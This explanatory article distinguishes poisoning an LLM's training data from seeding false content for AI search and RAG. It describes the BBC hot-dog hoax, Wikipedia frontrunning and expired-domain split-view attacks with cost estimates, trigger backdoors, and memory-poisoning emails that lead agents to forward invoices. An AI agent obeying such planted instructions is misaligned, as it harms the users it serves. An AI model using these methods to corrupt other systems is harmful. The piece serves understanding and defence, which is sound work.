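# Data poisoning and content seeding: corrupting what a model learns versus planting what it will look up

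## Trained weights and retrieved text

Data poisoning and content seeding are two ways of getting false text into the answers of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A statement in an answer may come from the model's training, months or years before anyone asked the question, or from a document that the software around the model fetched a few seconds before the answer appeared. People have exploited both routes, and readers often cannot tell which one a given statement came from.

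In an invented example, a blog post claims that water from the Lindmoor spring dissolves kidney stones. The spring doesn't exist, and no study supports the claim. Later, someone asks a chatbot which mineral waters help against kidney stones, and it recommends Lindmoor.

### From the web page into the weights

On the training route, a crawler must first find the post. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Some AI companies run their own crawlers. Many developers also use the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies part of the web and gives the result away. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a crawl from 2 to 18 June that captured 2.10 billion pages, 479 million of them at addresses no earlier crawl had visited. A page only weeks old can get into the archive, though many pages never do.

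Software then extracts the running text and discards menus, scripts and layout. In the June archive, the raw captures take up 82.68 tebibytes compressed, and the extracted text 5.69.

Filtering comes next and removes most pages. The large commercial developers publish little about it, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes nearly everything about its Olmo models, including the data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents and kept 38.7 billion, or roughly 15%, after applying rules about language and simple signs of quality. They then removed duplicates, sorted the rest by topic and scored each document for quality. The score affected how often a document appeared in the training data. In one example, the bottom 40% was left out and the top 5% was included seven times. The Lindmoor post could be removed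 at any of these steps, but if it looked like a well-written medical article, it could also appear in the training data several times.

Developers measure the remaining text in tokens, the units of text a model processes and generates. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. The cleaned sources for Olmo 3 came to about 9 trillion tokens, from which Ettinger and colleagues drew a training mix of about 6 trillion.

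Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of learning, runs the model over that mix. The model is in essence one enormous formula, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in it, some 32 billion of them in the larger Olmo 3. Given the opening of a text, the formula yields a probability for every token that might follow. Training compares this prediction with the token that did follow, then shifts the weights very slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ for the tokens of a document, pretraining looks for values of $\theta$ that make

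$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

small over the whole corpus. Nothing in the expression refers to truth. If the Lindmoor post is in the mix, some of the steps raise the probability of "kidney stones" after "Lindmoor water dissolves", just as other steps raise the probability of "Paris" after "the capital of France is".

The model does not store the post as a record. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about the technology, includes a card explaining that a language model is not a database and that nothing inside it works like a lookup. Models can sometimes reproduce a training passage word for word, but they generate it one token at a time, and the weights keep no dependable record of the web address it came from, so a claim learned in training has no source attached.

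A pretrained model continues text but is not yet very good at answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Olmo 3 was trained on example answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and then with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Between pretraining and post-training, Ettinger and colleagues added a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, chosen more carefully than the pretraining data. Some of these tokens were synthetic question-and-answer text derived from Reddit and Wikipedia, so a claim from the web can reach the weights in reworded form.

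A model's training cutoff is the date when its training data end, though a single date is usually a simplification. In Olmo 3, the scientific PDFs run to December 2024, a set of mathematical web pages to September 2024 and Wikipedia only to March 2023, while the models came out in late 2025. Even in the best case, then, many months would pass between the Lindmoor post's publication and its first possible appearance in an answer through training.

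### From the web page into the context

Retrieval adds text to a model's context without changing its weights. The context is the text available to the model while it answers, including the user's question, the earlier conversation, the developer's instructions and anything else the software adds. Its size is limited, to about 65,000 tokens in Olmo 3. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, fetches passages relevant to the question, adds them to the context and has the model write its answer from them. The passages may come from a company's own files or from the web. AI search is RAG on the open web, offered as a consumer service with citations. Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews and the search function in ChatGPT are examples.

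In the notation from pretraining, a model with weights $\theta$ draws its answer $a$ to a question $q$ from $p_\theta(a \mid q)$. With retrieval, it draws the answer from $p_\theta(a \mid q, d)$, where $d$ is the fetched passages. Training changes $\theta$, whereas retrieval changes only the text that the answer is conditioned on.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes AI search in four steps. Software rewrites the question as a search query, a search engine returns candidate pages, another program reranks them by relevance and credibility, and the model writes a cited answer from the passages that remain.

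The rewriting can change a question a good deal. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about the latest cancer drugs aimed at a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for the protein's name, a few keywords and the year, then send narrower queries after seeing the results. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the same step in chat histories donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts ran to more than 20 words, while almost all the resulting queries had fewer than 10 to 15, and the queries drew on the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok. Whether the Lindmoor post comes up depends on these queries, which the person asking about mineral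 water did not write.

The sources retrieved also depend on the service. In the donated histories, Reddit and YouTube dominated the search results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. ChatGPT's searches returned an average of about 43 web addresses per prompt, and its answers cited about four of them.

Retrieval can be fast. Liu and colleagues published test pages and found that the AI search services that cited them took between 24 hours and more than five days. In a separate trial, one service cited a new page within an hour. The Lindmoor post could therefore appear in an answer, with a link, on the day it went online.

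The link is not guaranteed, however. Amani and colleagues split answers into individual claims and checked each against the pages the search had returned. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages the answer did not cite. These figures don't show where the claims came from, since a model may have learned the same information in training. At least a further 15 to 20% of claims matched none of the retrieved pages, and Amani and colleagues think these probably came from the weights. An answer that cites sources can therefore still contain claims learned in training.

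A single page can also be used for both training and retrieval. OpenAI has separate crawler settings for training (GPTBot) and search (OAI-SearchBot), and a site owner can allow one and block the other. If a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. The Lindmoor post could appear in search results this week and be used to train a new model next year.

### Whether a search took place

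A chatbot with a search function does not use it for every question. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT "may search the web automatically" when a question would benefit from current information, and answers that used search "may include citations". The user can ensure a search by selecting it from a menu. Otherwise, whether a search happens depends on the model and the developer's instructions, and the user can't tell from an answer without links whether there was one.

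How often models choose to search varies widely. Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four companies' models through their APIs. They also counted searches in the donated histories, where a turn is one prompt and its reply.

| Company | Model tested | Prompts that led to a search, of 1,000 | Share of donated turns with a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 6.1% |
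| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 2.6% |
| xAI | Grok-4.3 | 766 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 4.8% |

Claude searched most in the controlled test and least in the histories, but the two columns measure different things. The histories include older models and different users with different questions, and the share of searches in them has been rising over time. The consumer products also come with instructions that the bare models lack, though these have a limited effect. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions of GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still far above GPT-5.3-chat's own 140. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the instructions of o4-mini raised its searches only to 169.

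Whether a model searches also depends on the question. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 questions about common knowledge and 200 about news from two days in November 2025, which they believed was after the cutoffs of the models they tested. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90 to 92% of the news questions and on only 2 of the 200 others. Mistral Small searched on about 20% of the news questions and often declined to answer instead. Part of this was due to wording, since more than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent". On a measure that rewards searching and then answering correctly, where 1 is perfect, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with such a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on questions without one. A question about mineral water and kidney stones contains no date and concerns a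 familiar subject, so some models would probably answer it from their weights.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan had programmatic access to all five products they tested, but they still could not establish when Gemini 2.5 Flash had searched. Their indicator counted any response as a search.

Services built around search rely on it more heavily. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) gives a median of 9 links per query for Google's AI Overviews and 4 for a search version of GPT, compared with 0 for a GPT model that could call a search tool if needed. AI search still sometimes returns answers with no sources. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary web pages, with ChatGPT's search switched on. Of the 2,848 responses, 252 (8.8%) had no citations. The share was 5.7% for politics,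 8.2% for the environment and 11.6% for health.

Allaham and Diakopoulos infer from these responses that the models drew on internal knowledge. That is probably right for many of the responses, but a missing citation is only indirect evidence that a model did not search. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries and found 56 AI Overviews and 121 Gemini responses without sources. Some drew on internal knowledge, such as a reply to a request for the letters of the alphabet. Others did not answer the query. For example, Gemini could not suggest places for lunch because it had no access to the user's location.

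The figure also varies with the service and the questions. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues used a different set of questions, covering products, technical documentation, news and matters of opinion. They found that Grok and Perplexity gave citations on every question, ChatGPT on 98.3% and Google's AI search on 80.8%.

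## What separates poisoning from seeding

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". He claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters and ranked them by their results at a fictional 2026 championship in South Dakota. He put himself first and filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had given permission. Less than 24 hours later, Google's AI Overviews, the Gemini app and ChatGPT repeated the ranking when he asked about the subject, but Claude did not.

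Nearly everything known about this case suggests that the cause was web search, not poisoned training data. The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the account on his blog, Schneier on Security, in a post titled *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), which he began by saying that creating a website is all it takes to poison training data.

The timing alone makes training a very unlikely explanation, since developers spend months collecting and filtering data before a model comes out. After some answers noted that the ranking might be a joke, Germain added the words "this is not satire" to the page. His impression, which was not based on a count, was that the chatbots then treated the claim more seriously for a while. If he was right, the software was reading the page, because a new sentence could not otherwise affect answers that quickly.

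He gave a fuller account in an interview, Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, and mentioned a second hoax page, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. The host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, googled the subject while they talked, and the AI Overview brought up his website and two of his invented officers, Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland and Officer Maria Rodriguez of Miami. An anonymous reader also pasted an answer from Grok under Schneier's post when the post was less than four hours old. The answer described the hot-dog hoax and listed the publications that had covered it, including Schneier's blog. Nobody can verify a pasted answer, but if this one is genuine, Grok must have found such a recent post by searching.

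Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that put her in first place after a later contest, but the chatbot she hoped to fool kept naming Germain. Germain attributes this to having more "search engine juice" from his own page, a BBC article that repeated the claim while calling it false, and several blog posts. This is consistent with the chatbot searching the web, but it is weaker evidence than the timing because repetition also affects what a model learns in training.

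The answers soon changed, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Google's AI Overview now answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. After further questions, it described a case of misinformation without naming Germain or linking to him. ChatGPT first made up a list of hypothetical champions. With more prompting, it attributed the story to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to Germain's page. Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had caught on. They may have, but many articles about the hoax were also online by then, and a service that retrieved them could answer differently without any change to its model's weights.

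Journalists have blamed both training data and live search, sometimes within one article. Gizmodo calls the stunt a search-optimisation trick, then blames companies for feeding scraped pages into their models without checking them. In Italy, Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione* explains that chatbots turn to the web when their training data hold no answer. In Romania, Jurnalul's *Cum faci AI-ul să mintă* cites specialists who also trace the problem to live search.

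The label affects how a developer would try to fix the answer. One who took Schneier's title literally would look for the page in the training corpus, remove it and retrain the model. The hot-dog ranking would still appear, because the search engine would keep returning the page.

### Two definitions

An answer from a chatbot with search depends on two bodies of text. One is the training corpus $C$, from which training computed the weights $\theta$. The other is the collection $D$ that the retriever, the program that selects passages, can reach when someone asks a question, whether that is the part of the web a search engine covers or a company's few thousand files. With $R(q, D)$ for the passages that the retriever selects for question $q$, the service draws its answer $a$ from

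$$p_{\theta(C)}\big(a \mid q,\; R(q, D)\big).$$

Training-data poisoning means deliberately placing text in $C$ to change $\theta$ in a way the attacker wants. Content seeding means deliberately placing false material in $D$, where a retrieval system or web search will find it when a question comes up. This does not change $\theta$. Knowledge-base poisoning is content seeding in which the attacker can write directly to the collection.

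Research on the security of RAG describes the retrieval side in much the same terms. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) writes the altered collection as $D' = D \cup D_{\mathrm{poi}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{poi}}$ is the set of planted documents, and specifies that the attacker modifies neither the retriever nor the model. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, add what success requires: the retriever must rank the planted document among the top few for the question, and the model must then adopt its claim. Leaving aside mistakes that the model would have made unaided,

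$$P(\text{attacker's answer}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

Neither factor depends on getting anything into the training corpus, whereas an attacker who poisons training data depends on every step from crawling through post-training.

The definitions also suggest a test, which is to ask the same model again, with its weights unchanged, in an empty conversation with retrieval switched off. If the model still names Germain as the champion, the claim is in the weights, since no model would arrive at it by chance. Anyone can do this with a model that runs on their own computer, but users of a commercial service may not be able to switch retrieval off.

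### How they differ in practice

| | Training-data poisoning | Content seeding |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A text that crawlers collect and filters keep, or a way into the post-training data | A page that ranks well for the question, or write access to a private collection |
| Delay | Usually many months | An hour to several days on the web; in a private collection, the time until the next indexing |
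| After the page is deleted | The effect stays in the weights, and archived copies can enter later training | The effect fades as search indexes and stored copies expire |
| Who is affected | Users of that model and of models derived from it, with or without search | Users of any service that retrieves the page, whichever model it runs |
| Visibility of the source | None | Often a link, though the answer may not cite the page behind the claim |
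| Repair | Train again from clean data, train further, or block the answer | Correct or delete the page, or keep it out of the search results |

Attackers' access to the data varies more than a table can show. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers too readily assume an attacker can reach the data at all. It gives the example of Meta, which thoroughly filtered the web text for its Llama models, and adds that developers supervise the production of post-training data. The paper also doubts that attackers can easily reach the database behind a RAG system, because it is an internal resource whose owner can restrict who writes to it. That description fits a hospital's files, but AI search retrieves from the open web, and Germain needed only his own website.

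Seeding and poisoning also spread differently. Germain's page reached users of Google and OpenAI, which train separate models, at the same time because both services searched the web. It affected only people who asked about a very odd subject. A claim in the weights of a downloadable model is in every copy, including those on machines without an internet connection, and the person who planted it can no longer change or withdraw it.

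The effects of poisoning may not last in the weights, however. He and colleagues cite experiments in which later training on human preferences weakened or removed what a model had learned from poisoned examples. Deleting the original page does not change the weights, but further training may weaken or remove the effect even if no one has noticed it.

### Statements, triggers and instructions

On either route, the planted text can be a false statement that the attacker wants the system to repeat, or an instruction for the model to carry out. It can also produce a behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase, the trigger, is present. On the training route, this is called a backdoor.

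| What the attacker plants | Acting through the weights | Acting through the context |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The Lindmoor post in a pretraining corpus | Germain's hot-dog ranking on a web page |
| Triggered behaviour | Some 250 documents that teach a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase | A document that the retriever selects only when the question contains a chosen phrase |
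| Instruction | No clear example | An email that tells an AI assistant to forward invoices to a stranger |

False statements on the retrieval side can be elaborate. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The planted passage states that older cast lists credit Greg Wise, but that newly catalogued studio contracts have corrected the record in favour of Hugh Grant. The passage contains no command, only claims for the model to weigh against the rest of its context and what it learned in training.

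An ordinary seeded page differs only slightly from a triggered one, since any seeded page is retrieved only when a question matches it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, classifies an attack as corpus poisoning if it works on the target question as people would normally ask it, and as a backdoor if it works only when a specific trigger is present. A company that tests its assistant on a few hundred normal questions might find a false statement planted by corpus poisoning, but it would have little chance of hitting on a backdoor's trigger phrase.

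The cell is empty because an instruction works only if a model is reading it in order to do something. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the tokens in a sentence such as "forward all invoices to this address" but does not act on it. An attacker who wants to train a model to obey such instructions has to supply examples of the behaviour, which belong in the row above. The nearest thing to an exception would be a developer that has one language model rewrite web pages as training text for another. An instruction on a page could then, in principle, steer the rewriting model through its context and change the text it produces, which would affect the weights of the model trained on that text.

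Some attacks don't fit the grid well. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes jamming, in which an attacker plants a single "blocker" document that makes a system refuse to answer certain questions. The attacker benefits from the refusal, even though the system gives no false answers.

### Rival classifications

Lu and colleagues treat the two routes as separate attacks. In their account, data poisoning modifies training data and so affects the learned parameters, while knowledge poisoning modifies the external collection and can affect answers without retraining. The distinction matters mainly for defence. *RAG Security and Privacy* states that because knowledge poisoning leaves the parameters unchanged, protection has to operate at the point of retrieval.

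Many of these researchers agree on the mechanism but use conflicting names for it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* uses "corpus poisoning" for planting documents in a RAG collection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses "knowledge poisoning" and extends it to files, graphs and stored memories. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls the same attack "data poisoning" and explains that, unlike attacks on a model's parameters, it needs no access to the weights. *ToxicRAG*, however, uses "data poisoning" for the attack that changes the weights. Schneier's title looks less careless given this inconsistency, although he did write "training data".

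He et al. prefer one broad concept, which they call lifecycle-aware data poisoning. They divide a language model's life into stages: pretraining, post-training, fine-tuning for a particular task, examples in the prompt, retrieval, and agents. Each stage has its own data, which an attacker might corrupt. The best support for the concept comes from their survey of published attacks. Across these stages, researchers keep assuming the same kind of attacker, someone who can add or alter part of the data but has no access to the model. A company responsible for a whole product also has to protect all of this data, whichever part of the system reads it.

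The broad concept is less useful for explaining what happens after the material is planted. He and colleagues argue that later stages of training dilute the poison, which is one of the two main difficulties they see for attackers. A page that a search engine fetches when a user asks a question goes through no later training. Their objection about access is also much weaker for the open web than for Llama's post-training data. Two of the paper's strongest general claims therefore hold for poisoned training data but fail for a page like Germain's, which is a good reason to keep separate names even under a common heading.

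*LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) classifies cases by what the actor does. It describes LLM grooming as flooding public sources, such as web archives, with fabricated narratives so that AI systems repeat them. In the narrow sense, the term covers the contamination of training corpora before a model's release. The broader sense also includes malicious prompts and the exploitation of RAG after release. One of Danet's cases is the Pravda network, a set of Russian propaganda sites. Classifying by the actor's conduct suits the study of propaganda, because someone who runs thousands of sites does the same work whether models train on the text or retrieve it, and an investigator may be able to prove the campaign without knowing how a chatbot works internally.

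The concept is less useful for explaining how answers go wrong. Danet writes that narratives entering through training or RAG are "statistically assimilated by the model", but a model does not assimilate a page it reads in its context, because its weights stay the same. The contrast with "classical data poisoning", which Danet confines to datasets that developers curate, is also less sharp than it looks, since He et al. already count the contamination of web-scraped pretraining data as data poisoning. The term adds scale and political purpose, and both can be present whether the material enters through training or RAG.

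The US standards agency NIST comes closer to dividing attacks by the route they take. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage of the life cycle at which the attacker acts and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, it lists data poisoning as a supply chain attack, along with tampering with the model itself. It covers indirect prompt injection, which plants instructions in material that a model will read later, in a separate section.

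### One page on both routes

A defender of Schneier's title could reply that Germain's page may also end up in training data. The same crawl can feed both a search index and a training corpus, and someone who publishes a false page need not care which one it reaches. The defender could then argue that if the publisher doesn't choose between them, a definition that depends on that choice is artificial.

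The premise is true, but the definitions classify how a text takes effect, not the page or its author. In the notation above, one page can belong to both $C$ and $D$, which gives it two chances to alter an answer, at different times and with different odds. The hot-dog page took effect through $D$ in February 2026. If a model trained on later crawls repeats the ranking with search switched off, the page will have taken effect again, this time through $C$, and the remedy will be different. This may well not happen, because the same crawls will contain many articles that call the ranking a hoax.

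Authors can also choose, to some extent, whether their pages are used for training or for search. OpenAI lets a site use a file called robots.txt to block its training crawler and admit its search crawler. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, set up test pages on their own servers and logged how AI search services requested them. OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers did not follow robots.txt, whereas Anthropic's read the file before fetching pages. OpenAI says the rules may not apply when a user's question prompts the fetch. It is therefore harder to keep a page out of AI search while offering it for training than to do the reverse.

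Intention matters for the labels because both definitions contain the word "deliberately". If Germain wanted only to fool search and a training crawler later picks up his page, the claim reaches the weights through training, but that is an accident of his seeding and not a poisoning attack.

### Cases near the border

An employee who slips a false document into the company's files so that the internal assistant will quote it is committing knowledge-base poisoning. This doesn't involve the web, and the document may take effect within minutes. Such an insider can be more powerful than the attacker Lu and colleagues assume, who can add one document per question but cannot alter existing ones. An employee with editing rights can also delete the correct document. Deletion changes $D$ and can produce a false answer through the same route as content seeding, but it falls outside the definition of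 seeding because nobody has planted anything. If the company later fine-tunes a model on these files, the false document also becomes training data.

Indirect prompt injection also works through retrieval, but the attacker plants an instruction, which need not contain anything false. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes it for agents, which are language models that use software tools to do things such as read email or manage a calendar. The attacker puts the instruction into a message or document, and the agent may carry it out when it reads the text. Lu and colleagues call injection related to their own attack but distinct from it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also lists it separately, while *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* counts an attack that hijacks the prompt through retrieved text as knowledge poisoning.

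Commands and statements in retrieved text call for different defences. A developer can train a model to ignore the commands, and a well-behaved model loses nothing by doing so. It cannot ignore the statements, because they are the reason for retrieving the text. But a statement can work much like a command. Germain's added sentence, "this is not satire", was a false statement whose only purpose was to change how the software treated the rest of the page.

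Attacks on agents with memory are harder to classify as poisoning or seeding. Because a context has limited room, many agents save notes from one session and retrieve them in later ones. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misrepresents a user's wishes and asks the agent to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the request as the user's preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context.

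To measure this, they built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. They added a malicious text once, to a single item that the agent read, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Each new session's context contained only the user's request and whatever the memory system retrieved. All five memory systems could carry the attack into later sessions, though to very different degrees. Adapting the text to each system raised the attack's success by roughly 2% to 31%. In some cases the original note stayed in memory and was retrieved again. In others the agent acted on the note and recorded what it had done, which created new notes with the same content.

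None of this changes the weights, so memory poisoning belongs on the retrieval side, with $D$ now including the agent's own notes. Retrieval problems are usually quick to fix, but this one is harder. Deleting the email has no effect, and deleting the first note may not be enough if the agent has written others. How long a false answer lasts therefore doesn't reliably show whether it came from the weights or from retrieval.

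Stored copies of web pages weaken the same test. Chen and colleagues put unguessable codes on their test pages, asked a service about a page, changed the page and asked again. Through the companies' APIs, OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched the new version, about 60% of its follow-up answers still reflected the old one. All three services also reused pages fetched for one customer to answer others, so a person can get an answer based on an old copy without having asked about the page before.

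The delays on real websites were roughly similar. The researchers asked for public figures that only rise, such as the length of a blockchain, and compared the answers with the live values. Google's answers were almost always current, while OpenAI's typically lagged by about an hour, xAI's by about eight hours and Anthropic's by about eleven. On 90 frequently changing homepages, 7% of Anthropic's answers came from copies more than a week old.

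These timings are for pages that changed. A deleted page may behave differently, but a service that doesn't revisit the website cannot detect a deletion any sooner than an edit. If Germain took his page down and a chatbot repeated the ranking the next morning, the chatbot would most likely be using a stored copy, which still counts as part of $D$. Deleting a page also doesn't remove every copy that could be used for training, because developers can still use a copy in a Common Crawl archive years later.

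In another difficult case, the attacker poisons the retriever instead of the model that writes the answer. Many retrievers are trained models with their own weights. *Needle-in-RAG* mentions attacks that corrupt a retriever's fine-tuning data so that it selects documents containing the attacker's instructions, and *Retrieved But Not Reliable* includes retrievers among the targets of training-time backdoors. This is training-data poisoning because it changes learned weights, but the harmful text still reaches the answer through the context. Cleaning the document collection would remove that text, but the faulty retriever could still select malicious documents added later. Retraining only the model that writes the answer would fix neither the documents nor the retriever.

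Finally, a page can mislead with no attacker involved. Germain recalled in his interview that AI Overviews, soon after their launch, advised one person to mix glue into pizza cheese and another to eat at least one small rock a day. He attributed this to the system pulling in material from all over the internet. Suppose a humour site publishes a mock health column, and an AI search service repeats its advice as if it were serious. The text reaches the user the same way Germain's ranking did, and a filter that kept out one might keep out the other. But the humorist deceived nobody, so this is a retrieval error, not content seeding. The user could see the same answer in both cases, and only the page's author would know for certain which it was.

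## How planted text enters a training corpus

Text can't change a model's weights until it is in the training corpus. He and colleagues object that much research on poisoning assumes attackers can put it there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had already raised this objection in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and asked whether an outsider could get text into a corpus.

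How planted text enters a training corpus depends on what the attacker controls. Someone with write access to the dataset can add text directly. Someone who controls a source that developers openly use, such as a Wikipedia article, has to get the text into the copy the developers take. Someone who can only publish on the web doesn't know whether a crawler will visit or what the filters will remove. For this last attacker, the important quantity is the inclusion probability, the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in the final training corpus.

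### Write access to the dataset

An employee of the developer, or an intruder on its servers, can add text after the filters have run, so the text is almost certain to enter the corpus. In guidance written with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and several other agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists insiders and network intruders as threats to data that a developer has already collected and stored. It also warns that corrupted data can affect any later model built on the one trained with that data.

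This attacker needs a job at the company or a way into its systems. The defence is ordinary computer security, and the web page, the crawler and the filters are irrelevant.

### Control of a known source

Carlini's group described two ways an outsider can poison a dataset built from public sources. Both exploit the gap between a live website and the copy used for training.

Many datasets for training image models contain no images, because storing them would be expensive and could infringe copyright or privacy. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion image addresses with captions. Anyone who trains on it has to download the images, sometimes years after the list came out, when some of the domain names have expired. A person who buys an expired domain can put a different picture at the listed address, and everyone who downloads the dataset after that will receive it. Carlini and colleagues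 call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who use it see different images at the same address.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on lapsed domains and controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). With $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on which of ten datasets they chose. (A table in the same paper gives slightly lower figures.) Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. But COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of about 0.1% of its images.

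To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, logged the requests, and answered them all with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also checked whether someone had already tried this by looking for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, only one domain fit, and it belonged to a reseller who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found nothing malicious in a sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M.

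Split-view poisoning matters less for text. Common Crawl's archives contain the pages themselves, so changing a page later doesn't alter existing archives.

The second attack, frontrunning, does work on text, and the main example is Wikipedia. Anyone can edit an article, but volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. Developers, however, train on complete snapshots of the site, which Wikimedia produces twice a month for the English edition. If a false sentence is on the page when the software copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor deletes it a minute later. Copying the whole encyclopedia took nearly a day but followed a regular order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when a given article would be copied to within about half an hour. In 18 months of edit records, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

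An edit fails if it is made after the snapshot is taken, or so early that someone reverts it first. Balancing the two risks, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. This figure is better read as the chance that a single well-timed edit to an average article would get into the snapshot. Nobody could vandalise several hundred thousand articles in a day without running into blocks and limits on editing speed, as the researchers concede. They based the estimate on past records and made no edits themselves. They chose the best timing with hindsight, which raises the estimate, but they also allowed only one attempt per article and used cautious bounds throughout, which lower it.

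Non-English editions were often easier to poison, and 22 of 35 had a higher figure than the English one. The figures ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when an article will be copied. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily.

### What has changed since 2023

The defence against split-view poisoning is to publish a cryptographic hash with each address. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and any change to the file changes the code. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the download requests they had logged. Three datasets that appeared in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

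Checking hashes can also reject harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A developer who checked strictly would have to discard the other 1.8 million, including any that had only been resized.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness to frontrunning before the paper came out, and the paper suggested copying the articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until editors had reviewed recent changes. In May 2025, guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre still described snapshots taken at known times as a risk. But it repeated the 6.5%, $60 and $1,000 figures without new measurements, so it is only weak evidence that the process had stayed the same.

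Wikipedia now makes up a much smaller part of a typical corpus. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, but accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. Even with the Wikipedia-based questions and answers added in midtraining, an attacker using a known source can reach a smaller share of a modern model's training data than in 2023.

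Some publishers control so many sources that they don't need to time what they publish. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for text from Chinese state-coordinated media. They broke each Chinese-language document into five-word sequences and compared these with two collections of state media articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. According to the study's companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, that is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia.

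The method searches for wording rather than web addresses, so it can also find copies on sites the state doesn't run. Most of this material was presumably meant for human readers, in which case it isn't poisoning in the sense used here. But a government that wanted to poison a Chinese-language model would already have a large presence in the data. Nobody outside the companies can check how large that presence is in commercial corpora.

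### Publishing and hoping for a crawler

The author of the Lindmoor post has neither a password nor a Wikipedia snapshot to aim for, only a page on the open web.

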